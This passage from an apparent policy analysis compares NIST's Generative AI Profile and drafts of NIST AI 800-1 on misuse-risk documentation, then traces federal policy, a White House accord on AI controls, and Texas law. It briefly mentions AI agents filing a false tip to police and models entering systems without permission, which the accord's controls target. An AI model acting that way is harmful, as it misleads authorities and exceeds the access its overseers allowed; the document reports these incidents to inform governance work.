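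Better reporting rules could have shortened at most the last 11 of the 72 days, because nobody can report an event they haven't noticed. Other companies have also been slow. TechRadar reports that OpenAI notified Australia 84 days after a breach, and that Google took about four months to confirm one by its model Gemini. It also reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed roughly 30 such cases between July and October 2026, about half of which reached an outside party.

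One of the ten October practices is about notifying victims, so the article's main complaint, that the practices ignore them, is partly unfair. But the agencies wrote the practices for organizations that run agents, and the Philadelphia police do not. The document would give little help to a police department that wants to know how to recognize a false tip from an AI agent, or what records to keep when it receives one.

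### NIST's plans for incident guidance

The May 2026 workshop drew more than 400 participants, and NIST summarized the results in NIST IR 8621. The workshop followed from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which called for adding AI to "existing incident response doctrine and best-practices" in both the public and private sectors (quoted in Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026).

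Participants wanted common formats for documenting and reporting incidents and consistent terms for classifying them, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*. So two years after the Profile suggested its nine fields, there was still no agreed format. They also saw a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities, which the Profile had already recommended in GV-6.2-007.

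The workshop also showed that prompt record-keeping is more important for AI systems because their answers vary from run to run. Investigators may therefore be unable to reproduce an incident, and the original log may be the only evidence of what an agent did. Participants stressed keeping detailed records of the models, data sources, agents and outside suppliers in use, so that responders know what an incident involves.

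NIST plans to update SP 800-61, its main guide to incident response, and to set up a community of interest where organizations can exchange lessons. It will also look at what information AI incident reports need. According to MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*, Part A of the new guide might cover cybersecurity incidents involving AI systems, and Part B might cover misuse, malfunction and other unintended actions that may cause harm.

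Part B would therefore cover events that NIST now treats in separate documents. These could include a criminal's use of a model to plan ransomware attacks and an agent's false tip to the police. A developer could report both in the same way without first deciding whether anyone was to blame. NIST has committed to updating the guide but is still only considering Part B.

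## How specific are the recommendations, and what did the second draft change?

A company can put a recommendation into practice once it knows who should write what, by when, and in what format, who receives the document, and who checks it. NIST usually specifies some of these details and leaves the rest to the company. The more NIST leaves open, the harder it is for outsiders to compare companies that follow the same recommendation.

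### Six questions for ten recommendations

The table applies the questions to five recommendations from the Generative AI Profile and five from the second draft of NIST AI 800-1. Both sets cover planning, testing, deciding on a release, publishing a report and reporting incidents. "Yes" means two companies following the advice would probably reach the same answer. "Partly" means NIST gives a hint or an example, sometimes in another part of the same document. "No" means NIST leaves the decision to the company.

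| Recommendation | Who acts | What to write | By when | Who receives it | Format | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GV-1.3-003, plan for testing dangerous capabilities | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No | No |
| MS-2.11-001, limits of benchmarks | Partly | Partly | No | No | No | No |
| MG-1.3-001, reasons for accepting risks | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | No | No |
| MG-4.2-001, published performance reports | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
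| GV-4.3-002, incident reports | Partly | Yes | No | Partly | Partly | No |
| Practice 1.2, threat profiles | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Practice 4.1, capability tests | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Practice 5.3, basis for release | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | No | Partly |
| Practice 7.1, transparency reports | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Practice 7.3, reports of misuse | Yes | No | No | Partly | Partly | No |

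The Profile has three "yes" scores out of 30, and NIST AI 800-1 has 11. The first column explains much of the gap, because the U.S. AI Safety Institute wrote NIST AI 800-1 for the companies that build one kind of model, while the Profile is for anyone who designs, buys or uses generative AI. Without that column, the Profile has three out of 25 and NIST AI 800-1 has six. Someone else might score several cells a step higher or lower, but the scores in the last two columns would be hard to dispute because none of the ten recommendations specifies a format or assigns anyone to check the result.

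Practice 4.1 does well because readers can judge whether a test description is detailed enough to reproduce the test. Few other items have such a standard. Ten of the 36 call for a "summary", which could be almost any length.

Practice 7.1 identifies the public as the audience for transparency reports but is vague about when to publish them. The Institute recommends publishing "regularly" and gives each new major version as an example, but the developer decides what counts as major. If the company in the ransomware example gave its model a better web search tool, attackers could research more victims, yet the company might not call this a new version. The Institute also doesn't state whether the report should come out before the release, on the same day or months later.

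Practice 7.3 is the least specific of the five, because each developer defines the kinds of misuse it will report. One company might count only successful attacks and report three in a year, while another might count every account it closed for suspicious requests and report 3,000. Readers could not tell from these numbers which company's model was misused more.

Even where a recommendation scores "yes" for who acts, a developer first has to know whether its model is a dual-use foundation model. Schuett, Williams, Buhl and colleagues (2024), mostly researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, raised this problem in *Comments on the Initial Public Draft of NIST AI 800-1*. They estimated that developers had released at least 180 models of the right size and training method, or about 120 excluding narrow models such as those trained only on biological sequences. They thought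 that few if any of these posed serious risks in 2024, but that a cautious company might assume its own model did. They suggested listing models that are likely to qualify, such as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and models that are unlikely to, such as those that only handle images. The second draft keeps the executive order's definition but does not include such a list.

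### More documentation items, one practice fewer

The first draft has 21 practices and 32 documentation items, and the second has 20 and 36. The increase is uneven.

| Objective | Items in July 2024 | Items in January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Identify risks | 7 | 7 |
| 2. Plan | 2 | 5 |
| 3. Protect the model | 3 | 2 |
| 4. Measure risks | 8 | 5 |
| 5. Mitigate before release | 4 | 5 |
| 6. Monitor and respond | 6 | 9 |
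| 7. Disclose | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 32 | 36 |

These totals are a poor guide to how much a developer would have to write, because some of the growth comes from splitting one item into several. Under Objective 2, for example, the first draft has one item for a roadmap of safeguards and the steps to take if they prove inadequate. The second draft has separate items for the safeguards, the steps and the plans for updating both. The extra item under Objective 7 is the transparency report, which the first draft already recommended publishing but did not list as documentation.

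Other items are new in substance, including the comparison of past risk predictions with what happened, the plan for updating the threat profiles, and the internal list of weaknesses. Developers would also produce the full text of their vulnerability disclosure and safe harbor policies, whereas the first draft includes only a summary of the promise not to sue.

The second draft's cuts to Objective 4 removed some useful evidence. Under the first draft, a developer that used a proxy model to judge a new model's risk would record which tests showed the two were comparable and how they might still differ. The second draft has a looser version of this recommendation under Objective 1, where the developer writes its forecast.

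The second draft of NIST AI 800-1 drops the first draft's Practice 3.2, which recommended that a developer compare the predicted risk with its own tolerance before building a more capable model. The practice also recommended keeping the assessments of model theft made before major decisions. The second draft no longer asks for those records, but it keeps the advice on halting development.

### Softer wording

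The larger changes are in what the U.S. AI Safety Institute recommends. The next table compares the two versions on the points where the text became less demanding.

| Subject | July 2024 | January 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable risk (2.1) | Set a risk threshold for each threat profile and record it | Consider risk tolerance, and record the criteria for choosing safeguards |
| Release (5.3) | "Only pursue deployments where misuse risk is adequately managed" | "Adopt appropriate deployment strategies based on misuse risk assessments" |
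| If the risk is too high (5.3) | Modify, delay or cancel the release | Modify or delay the release |
| Proof that safeguards work | "Reliable evidence" | "Evidence" |
| Who is on the red team (4.2) | Outside experts who are independent of the developer | Independence is one factor to consider |
| Red-team record (4.2) | Results at varying levels of access, and the strategies tried | A high-level summary of results, with the team's own interpretation |
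| Who receives fuller information (7.2) | Independent people who are able to publicize deficiencies | Other developers, deployers and supply chain companies, as appropriate |
| Incident reports (7.3) | "Incidents and hazards", in a machine-readable format | "Misuse incidents", in a standardized format |

Some of these changes matter less than they seem to. The second draft drops "only pursue deployments" but still recommends that the developer record why it judged the risk to be within its tolerance. The word "hazards" appeared only in the title of the first draft's Practice 7.3, and the recommendations under that title were about verified misuse, so removing the word mainly removed a hint that developers should report dangers before they cause harm.

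The change to Practice 7.2 is more serious. Suppose the ransomware company's red team found a way around its monitoring and the company released the model anyway. Under the first draft, the company would regularly inform people who had no part in the release and could make the problem public. Under the second draft, it would inform its cloud provider, its business customers and perhaps its competitors. Most of these recipients have commercial reasons to keep quiet, and the Institute no longer recommends that any of them be free to speak. The practice's stated purpose also changed from promoting accountability to advancing the science of AI safety.

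The second draft also drops the red team's strategies, though it covers the team's goal, skills, time and access. If a team failed to get criminal help from the model, a reader would want to know whether it only reworded its requests or also split them between 50 accounts. The Institute also dropped its advice to state how long the red team's results should remain valid, although safeguards that work in July may fail by October, after someone publishes a new way around them.

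The second draft is stronger in other places. The first draft's formal process for handling concerns covered only employees and contractors, and the second adds the public. Transparency reports now cover tests done after release as well as before it. Developers should write their threat profiles "before training a model", whereas the first draft didn't specify when. The second draft also gives advice for cloud providers, app stores and other companies, which the first mentioned only briefly.

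NIST's announcement of the second draft lists five key updates: the appendix on evaluation methods, the appendices on particular risks, and material on marginal risk, open models and the supply chain. It does not mention the risk thresholds, the independent recipients or the new wording on release, so a reader who relied on it would think that the Institute had only added material.

### Should a developer declare its limit in advance?

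*CAIP Comment on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024), a summary by the Center for AI Policy, lists risk thresholds among the first draft's strengths, along with whistleblower protections and safe harbors, and treats them as signs that NIST had used the latest research. After the Institute removed the thresholds, the Center asked it to restore them, with each company setting its limit before measuring the risk.

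Schuett and colleagues instead wanted NIST to keep thresholds but stop using risk estimates as the test for release, because the estimates are still unreliable. If a company estimates $50 million in annual harm but the true figure could easily be $10 million or $200 million, a rule against releasing anything above $80 million would give a false sense of precision.

They preferred capability thresholds, which are limits on what a model can do without adequate safeguards. The ransomware company could declare in advance that if its model can research a target without human corrections, the company will release it only with monitoring that stops at least 80% of simulated attackers. Testers can check both the capability and the monitoring. Risk thresholds would help the company choose which capability triggers the rule, and would be one of several inputs to its release decision.

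Capability thresholds are easier to measure but, as Schuett and colleagues recognized, less principled, since people ultimately care about harm. A company could set a threshold at a capability that has little to do with what attackers need.

In the second draft, the Institute removed the risk thresholds, apparently accepting the criticism, but did not replace them with capability thresholds. It kept the term "risk tolerance", which Schuett and colleagues had criticized as undefined, and the new glossary does not define it. The Center for AI Policy and Schuett and colleagues disagreed about what developers should measure, but both proposals would have developers write down a limit before seeing the results. Outsiders could then see when a company had broken its own rule.

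### Who should see what

In 2024, the Center for AI Policy asked NIST to clarify the intended audience for the documentation. NIST then revised the whole text, but the question was still open in 2025, when the Center asked which documents developers should share beyond their public reports.

The Center for Democracy & Technology called the second draft "a marked improvement" and wanted NIST to encourage channels for outside feedback on developers' documents. It also suggested that companies hosting models for download could set norms for records of misuse risk, as Hugging Face, the largest such host, had already done for the cards that describe models. This could work well for open models, since a host can refuse a model that arrives without the documents, but it would do little for models available only through the developer's own servers.

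Some commenters wanted developers to share information with the government. Schuett and colleagues recommended that, before releasing a model that could greatly increase hackers' abilities, a developer tell the government its estimate of the risk and what officials could do to reduce it. The government could then spend more on defense before attackers had the model. They also wanted public reports to describe where people use a model, for what tasks, and how usage is changing, and incident reports to include near-misses. The second draft has none of these, though its appendix on chemical and biological risks suggests consulting the government. It also encourages developers to align their public reports with the G7 code of conduct and the commitments companies made in Seoul in 2024, which fits the same researchers' call for consistency between countries.

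By contrast, SIIA (2024), a trade association of nearly 400 software and information companies, warned that detailed public reports about misuse could help attackers. It also expected companies to hesitate to publish anything that might expose them to lawsuits. The second draft's appendices partly address the first concern by separating public from sensitive details. The fear of lawsuits is probably realistic, but any honest record of a known danger carries the same risk.

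Several groups also wanted better information after release:

- The think tank behind the Center for Data Innovation's *Comments to AISI on Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2024) asked for an incident reporting mechanism, although the first draft already recommended sending reports to incident databases. It also wanted NIST to address systems of several AI agents, in which one case of misuse can spread to the others.
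- The Center for AI Policy wanted reports to cover security incidents as well as confirmed misuse. A stolen copy of a model's weights is a serious event even if nobody has used it yet.
- The Institute for Security and Technology's *Comments on NIST AI 800-1* (2025) proposed a new Practice 6.6, under which developers would study the misuse they caught, the misuse they missed at first and the reasons safeguards failed. They would then fix the gaps and share the lessons.
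- The Center for Democracy & Technology wanted the monitoring itself to protect privacy, for example by showing staff only anonymous, aggregated information about what users type.

Practice 6.6 comes closest to specifying who checks, though the developer would be checking its own work. The second draft already recommends periodically testing the systems that detect misuse. The proposal would add a record of failures, which is harder for a company to present favorably than a description of its monitoring software.

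### The case for leaving things open

SIIA's main complaint was that NIST had recommended practices before anyone knew how to carry them out. It wanted NIST to provide technical guidance for each practice and to label a practice "aspirational" where no guidance existed. SIIA meant the label partly for lawmakers, who had begun to write NIST guidance into statutes, because it feared that a regulator might require a practice no developer could reliably carry out. Its example was the first draft's advice on release, where it expected people to read "managing" a risk as reducing it to zero. Developers of open models would find that hardest, because they have less control over how others use their work.

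The U.S. AI Safety Institute had its own reasons for keeping its recommendations flexible. It warns in the second draft that methods for evaluating models, measuring misuse risk and monitoring misuse "remain in flux". A company may be unable to match a criminal group's time and resources, and imitating some kinds of misuse, such as producing intimate images of real people, would be unethical. Few specialists understand chemical and biological weapons, and much of what they know is secret. The Institute also expects practice to vary with a developer's size and resources.

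The second draft moves partway toward SIIA's position. The Institute added the word "voluntary" to its opening sentence, along with a footnote explaining that current science may not allow a developer to achieve an objective fully, so the practices may only help it get closer. Companies can meet the objectives in a way "they deem appropriate and proportionate". But the Institute did not label individual practices, and it removed "aspirational" from the first draft's definition of an objective as "an aspirational outcome".

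Developers of open models seem to have influenced the second draft somewhat. The AI Alliance, a group of companies and universities that promotes open AI development, reported that NIST adopted many of its recommendations. In its announcement, NIST described changes to make the guidelines more proportionate and more useful for open developers.

The scientific argument justifies letting developers choose and explain their own methods, because nobody can prescribe the correct formula for the risk of a biological attack. But much of what the six questions leave open has nothing to do with measurement. A developer needs no new science to name the person who approved a release, date the decision, state its risk tolerance or list the people who received the file. SIIA's label would fit a claim that safeguards will hold against real attackers, but not a record of what a company decided and why.

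The argument about size is stronger, because a laboratory with 20 employees cannot produce the same documentation as one with thousands. Schuett and colleagues proposed different levels of practice to address this. Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations would follow the fuller practices and write a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The nuclear and aviation industries already use safety cases. Smaller developers could write fewer and simpler threat profiles. They acknowledged that computing power is an imperfect guide to danger, and a company that trains efficiently could build a strong model below the threshold. Even so, NIST could have given large developers exact instructions without burdening small ones.

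### Is the zero draft more exact?

NIST has since tried a more exact approach to documentation in general through its AI Standards Zero Drafts project, announced in March 2025. A zero draft is a detailed proposal that NIST writes with public input and then gives to a private standards body. NIST said people had told it that AI standards were needed quickly and that writing them required more kinds of expertise than the usual committees have. One of the two pilot topics is the public documentation of models and datasets. The other is testing, for which NIST plans a general framework that does not prescribe particular methods.

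The first question for reviewers in NIST's *Extended Outline* (September 2025) was whether the documentation templates balanced detail and flexibility, and which parts should be required, recommended or suggested. Amironesei and Dunietz answered it in their July 2026 draft, which was open for comments until 16 September. NIST plans to submit the finished text to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in international AI standards work. NIST is one of many members there, and the others may change the text.

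Amironesei and Dunietz report that many stakeholders, most notably in industry, told NIST that standardized documentation would take less time, effort and expertise to write and read. A fixed format can therefore be easier for companies than deciding what "key details" means.

The draft is far more exact about format than either of the earlier documents. It has numbered fields with definitions, and information that matches a field has to appear in that field or be referenced there. Organizations should provide versions for the public that both people and software can read. The draft is less exact about who does the work. Staff called documentarians coordinate it, but an organization should avoid leaving it all to one person. Documentation should start early, stay current and show when someone last updated it, but the draft sets no deadline relative to a model's release.

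The draft also makes checking easier, since anyone can look for the recommended fields. It doesn't assign anyone to check, but an organization that runs a certification scheme could require those fields.

The draft's content requirements are much weaker. The basic template for models has eight main fields, and only the first, which identifies the model, is required. Governance is recommended, and the other six, including training and evaluation, are optional. A single sentence giving a model's name, developer, version and release date could conform to the basic template. The default profile, a stricter version with more fields, adds a few requirements, such as a version number for the document itself and, in some cases, license terms. It still only recommends test results, and outside evaluations are optional.

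The default profile is stricter about datasets than about models. If people have publicly traced harm to a dataset or a similar one, its provider must include a risk analysis, but for a model in the same situation the analysis is only recommended. It is hard to see why the model should need less explanation. A dataset with a defined purpose also needs information on how its provider checked its quality and suitability.

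Amironesei and Dunietz defend the short list of requirements by arguing that the basic templates have to work for every kind of organization and model. Anyone can write a stricter profile for a particular field, such as one for medical datasets that requires a privacy policy. A profile for dual-use foundation models could require a risk analysis, red-team results and a statement of which tests the developer kept secret. Many of the 36 items in NIST AI 800-1 would then have a fixed place in a document. The draft contains only the two default profiles, one for datasets and one for models.

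The draft's scope also limits its usefulness for addressing misuse. It defines a model as only the architecture and parameters, so the templates do not cover software that screens a model's answers. According to CADE's *The Center for Democracy & Technology calls for stronger system-level guidance*, the Center for Democracy & Technology had asked for clearer guidance on documenting whole systems. Amironesei and Dunietz left systems for later because they judged system documentation practices less mature. In the ransomware example, the main safeguard is account monitoring. The draft lets the company describe this in an extra field, but the company could omit it and still conform.

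## What became of the guidance in federal policy?

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, five days after the U.S. AI Safety Institute published the second draft of NIST AI 800-1. NIST had written both that document and NIST AI 600-1, the Generative AI Profile, to carry out the order, but revoking it did not cancel them. NIST can give technical advice without an instruction from the President, and Congress had called for the framework behind the Profile in legislation. The revocation ended the White House's backing for the documents and removed the one federal legal duty that depended on NIST's testing advice.

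Three days later, Trump signed a second order requiring officials to review everything agencies had done under the old one, and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with his policy of American dominance in AI. NIST still took comments on the second draft until 15 March, as planned. The Federal Register notice, NIST's *Request for Comments on AISI's Draft Document*, cited Executive Order 14110, which Trump had already revoked when people commented in February and March.

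### Two new names for the institute

In June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). It stayed inside NIST, and NIST (2025) described it as industry's main point of contact in the government for testing commercial AI systems. FedScoop considered its role largely unchanged, since it would still evaluate models' capabilities and vulnerabilities.

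NIST also dropped the word "safety" from the name of its AI Safety Consortium, a group of about 280 companies, universities and other organizations that advise the agency on measurement, and relaunched it in May 2026 as the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* noted that the agency had not published any records of the group's meetings, goals or accomplishments. One of the consortium's six new task groups will work on documentation cards and another on chemical and biological security.

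The unit's second renaming followed the order of 29 September 2026 on the term "super intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump's AI Accord Draws Calls for Stronger Agency Resilience*, the order keeps the existing legal definition of AI for now, so the new term does not change which systems the unit covers. By mid-October, when it published its practices on AI incidents, the unit was called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

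The mission statement on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page lists guidelines on measuring and improving security, voluntary agreements with developers, and tests for "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons". The two appendices on specific risks in the second draft of NIST AI 800-1 cover the same three. The unit is also supposed to guard against burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. None of its listed tasks is about how companies should record or publish their own risk decisions, although "guidelines and best practices" could include that.

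### The AI Action Plan

In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove the AI RMF's references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. Most of the framework's advice on documentation could survive this revision, because a company can document its system's security or test results without mentioning these subjects.

The Generative AI Profile would be harder to edit because its twelve risks include information integrity, harmful bias and environmental impacts. The White House's instruction covered the AI RMF, not the Profile, but the Profile's action numbers are based on AI RMF subcategories. If NIST deleted or renumbered those subcategories, some action numbers would refer to the wrong subcategory or to one that no longer exists.

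The Plan also gave NIST more work, including the consortium's new scope and a draft on securing AI data centers. NIST reports that the Plan tasked CAISI with collaborating with leading American AI developers. NIST is also still building on the AI RMF. Its main AI page, *Super intelligence* (2017), retitled since the September order, lists a concept note for another profile, on trustworthy AI in critical infrastructure.

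### Status of the two documents in December 2026

As of 5 December 2026, NIST AI 800-1 is apparently still a draft, neither finalized nor withdrawn. Several sources support this, but some are weak.

NIST AI 800-1 appears to have still been a draft in March 2026. NIST (2026) includes both its first and second drafts in a list of current drafts dated 2 March 2026, but this is weak evidence because the list also includes a 2021 draft on bias in AI that NIST published in final form in 2022. NIST's *Guidelines* (2024) page is somewhat better evidence. In March 2026 it still listed only the second draft, invited comments by a deadline that had passed a year earlier, and used the name U.S. AI Safety Institute. Digital Policy Alert's policy tracker entry, *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*, recorded no step after the comment period closed.

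The most recent evidence is the list of AI news on NIST's website as of 5 December 2026. It includes the October incident practices and several newer guidelines, but no final version of AI 800-1, no notice of its withdrawal, and no revised AI RMF or Profile. An agency can drop a draft without announcing it, so the lack of a notice does not show that NIST is still working on AI 800-1.

The unit has published other documents in the same series, including AI 800-2 on benchmarks and AI 800-3 on statistics. NIST AI 800-4 summarizes workshops and research on monitoring AI systems after release. On 24 November 2026, CAISSI released a draft on uplift studies. Comments on it are due by 22 February 2027, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026).

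These newer documents mostly develop single topics from Objectives 4 and 6 of AI 800-1, which cover tests and monitoring. A developer that wants NIST's advice on forecasting misuse, writing threat profiles or explaining a release still has to use a draft from January 2025. The draft's advice on records may have aged fairly well, since a company can still name its proxy models and state its reasons, but its descriptions of what models can do are much more out of date.

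The Generative AI Profile is a final document, and NIST has not revised it. In September 2026, NIST still listed it with its original date of 26 July 2024 and described it as written "pursuant to President Biden's Executive Order (EO) 14110".

### Guidance, promises and legal duties

A company that ignores a NIST guideline breaks no promise or law. A company that breaks a voluntary commitment it signed can damage its reputation, and if customers relied on the commitment, they or a regulator might argue that the company deceived them. A legal duty comes from a statute, regulation or contract, and a court or regulator can enforce it whether or not the company still agrees.

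Executive Order 14110 legally required companies training models with more than 10²⁶ operations to report their red-team results and how they protected the training process and the model weights. The requirement relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the President demand information from industry. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule that would have made these reports quarterly, but it had not finalized the rule when Trump revoked the order.

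The reporting duty would have covered only part of what AI 800-1 recommends recording. If the ransomware company's model had been large enough, the company would have had to give the government its red-team results and an account of its security. The order did not specifically call for the company's forecast, its list of threat profiles or its reasons for release. NIST's guidance never shaped these reports as the order intended, because AI 800-1 never got beyond a draft.

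A different federal disclosure requirement may still emerge. On 11 December 2025, Trump signed an order telling the chair of the Federal Communications Commission to consider a federal reporting and disclosure standard for AI models, as Mondaq's *President Trump Issues Executive Order On "Ensuring A National Policy Framework"* explains. The standard's main purpose would be to override conflicting state laws. The commission could begin considering it only after the Commerce Department had published an evaluation of those laws.

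### Federal purchasing

NIST guidelines often become binding through government contracts, and a supplier that refuses to follow them loses the business. The best-known example is SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls. According to Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security*, contractors have to implement it under federal acquisition rules and under FedRAMP, the government's approval program for cloud services.

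Neither NIST AI 600-1 nor NIST AI 800-1 appears to have become a condition of federal contracts. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets purchasing policy for federal agencies, took a more limited step in December 2025, when it told agencies to ask sellers of large language models for an acceptable use policy, a model, system or data card, instructions for users, and a way for users to give feedback.

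This resembles the Profile's advice to buyers, but OMB was carrying out a July 2025 order against ideological bias in the models that agencies buy. The documents are therefore meant to help agencies judge whether a model is truthful and neutral. A seller could supply all of them without explaining who might misuse its model or how much risk it accepted. Still, vendors that want federal customers now have a commercial reason to write a model card, which they did not get from either NIST document.

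Parts of AI 800-1 could also reach contracts through SP 800-53, if agencies required suppliers to follow a version of its controls adapted to AI. In 2025 NIST was planning a series of these adapted versions, called overlays, for securing AI systems. ExecutiveGov reported that the draft of AI 800-1 was one of four sources for them. The draft's advice on protecting model weights would fit most easily, since SP 800-53 already deals with access to sensitive systems. The advice on release decisions has no obvious place there.

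CAISI influences purchasing more directly through its own tests. In 2026 it signed a memorandum with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for other agencies, to support evaluations of models for USAi, a government platform for using AI. Good test results might persuade an agency to adopt a model even if the developer has kept few records on it.

### Testing agreements with developers

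In August 2024, Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to give the U.S. AI Safety Institute access to major new models before and after their release. The institute and its British counterpart then tested a model from each company before release. In May 2026, the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to submit their models to CAISI, which would study their effects on national security.

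The department soon removed its press release about the agreements, according to Washington Technology's *NIST aims for summer release of AI cyber guidelines* (2026), which cited a Washington Post report that blamed sensitivities within the White House. The removal doesn't mean the agreements ended, but it left the public without the official account of them.

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an order asking companies to let the government test their most powerful models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier version allowed up to 90 days. Prairie Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026) quotes a clause that bars interpreting the testing program as a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

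Under Trump's AI executive order, NIST is to help the NSA and CISA build a classified benchmark for determining which models the order covers, though the NSA sets the threshold, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. David Sacks, a technology investor who advises Trump, wrote that the order was meant only for models with a meaningful jump in hacking ability, not for each new version of an existing model.

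The model in the ransomware example might well fall below that threshold because it does not break into computers itself. Under AI 800-1, the developer would still examine its use by criminals.

For models above the threshold, government tests are in one way better evidence than a developer's own documentation, because officials can see what the model does without relying on the company's summary. But CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* notes that the tests are subject to confidentiality and nondisclosure rules. Customers and outside researchers may therefore learn nothing from them. The public still depends on the transparency report that AI 800-1 recommends but no federal rule requires.

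### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026, executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX went further than an agreement on testing and signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. The accord is one page long, according to *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a summary by the law firm Crowell & Moring. Trump called it "morally binding" and described the approach as corporate "self-policing". The commitment is voluntary, so it creates no new legal duty.

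The companies promised four layers of control. Internal controls monitor models for dangerous abilities and stop them from hacking or otherwise getting into systems in unintended ways. An internal team checks that the controls work and fixes any problems. An independent outside auditor or evaluator also checks the controls, and an independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the outside reviewer.

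Officials met the companies on 3 December 2026 and set dates, according to a White House statement reported in CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The table lists the dates beside the closest advice in NIST AI 800-1.

| Commitment | Date | Closest advice in NIST AI 800-1 |
|---|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety | 31 December 2026 | Outside evaluators and auditors can use the developer's documentation |
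| Announce a process for controls that monitor models' alignment and keep them from accessing systems in unexpected ways | 31 December 2026 | Little, because the guidelines cover misuse by people |
| Have minimum internal standards for internal controls | 31 January 2027 | The 20 practices, as far as they concern misuse |
| Hold a meeting of the independent board committee to review compliance | 31 January 2027 | The recorded basis for a release, with no named decision-maker |

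The wording of the last commitment is weaker than the others. The companies "will aim" to have the committee meet by that date.

The Accord's main advance over the NIST documents is that it names people who check and gives the board a defined job.

The Accord is much less exact about what the auditor checks. It sets no common testing method and appoints no government auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, and the companies are to meet regularly to work out standards and best practices themselves. "Minimum" could therefore mean different things at Nvidia, which mainly sells chips, and at OpenAI. The reports go to the board committee, so outsiders will see the findings only if a company publishes them.

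The published descriptions of the Accord don't assign NIST any part in writing these standards. NIST's October incident practices deal with the same problem as the first layer, models that enter systems without permission, and the signatories could borrow from them. A separate group of senior officials, the Super Intelligence Force, is to coordinate federal policy and report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days of its announcement on 4 October. Its report is therefore due by about 1 February 2027, a day after the companies' standards.

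Bill Wright, head of government affairs at the data storage company Everpure, told MeriTalk that auditors need to see what data a company used to train its models, how those models changed over time, and what they did once deployed. The records that NIST recommends in the two documents would supply much of this information. An auditor could ask for all of these records when work begins in January, but under the Accord a company and its auditor could agree on a much shorter list.

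## Where have state laws given the guidance legal effect?

State lawmakers have attached more legal consequences to NIST's advice than federal officials have. In Texas, following the Generative AI Profile can form part of a company's legal defense against liability. Colorado lawmakers gave the AI RMF a similar role but repealed the law before it took effect. California, New York and Illinois require the largest developers to explain how they use national standards and to publish or report some of what NIST recommends recording, but none of the three states mentions NIST in the duties themselves.

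### Texas and the Generative AI Profile

The *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act* (HB 149) took effect on 1 January 2026. It bans a few uses of AI, and most of the bans depend on intent. For example, it prohibits deploying a system intended to encourage self-harm or to discriminate unlawfully against a protected group. An unequal effect on a group is not enough to prove intent to discriminate. Health care providers must also tell patients when they use AI in treatment.

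The attorney general enforces the act and must give a company 60 days' notice before suing. If the company fixes the violation in that time, documents the fix and makes any necessary changes to its policies, the attorney general cannot sue. Otherwise a court can impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation it considers curable, $80,000 to $200,000 for one it considers incurable, and up to $40,000 a day for a continuing violation.

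A company has a defense against liability if it discovers its own violation through feedback from others, testing such as red-teaming, following state agencies' guidelines, or an internal review. Only for the internal review must the company also "substantially" comply with the most recent version of the Profile or another nationally or internationally recognized framework for managing AI risk.

A company that follows the Profile is protected only if it also found the violation itself. A company that finds a violation by red-teaming has a defense even if it has never used the Profile. The legal benefit of following NIST's advice is therefore quite small.

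The act does not define substantial compliance, and NIST did not write the Profile as a set of requirements. A court would be unlikely to accept three of the Profile's 212 actions as substantial compliance, but it could not reasonably require all of them, since many would not apply to a given company. A company would probably have to show that it had reviewed the actions, chosen those that fit its system, explained why it left out the others, and carried out the chosen actions before it discovered the violation. Its inventory, test results and reasons for accepting risks would be the main evidence.

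Suppose a clinic uses a chatbot to advise patients after surgery. While reviewing the clinic's AI inventory, staff notice that nobody has told the patients they are talking to software. The clinic could produce the inventory entry, the supplier's model card and its test records. The attorney general might answer that the clinic had neglected MP-5.1-003, the action closest to the violation, which recommends considering whether to tell people they are dealing with generative AI. The court would then have to decide whether missing that action matters more than following 50 others.

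Courts have had little time to consider such questions, and the 60-day rule will keep many of them from reaching a judge. The clinic, for example, could start telling its patients.

Texas lawmakers tied the defense to the "most recent version" of the Profile, so NIST can change what the defense requires without a vote in Texas. If NIST removed the actions on harmful bias, a company could ignore bias and still comply with the Profile.

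The act may encourage record-keeping mainly through the attorney general's power to investigate. After a consumer complaint, the attorney general can demand descriptions of a system's purpose, training data, performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring. Most of these are among the 13 items in action MS-2.9-002, so a company that had followed it could answer quickly.

### Colorado's repealed defense

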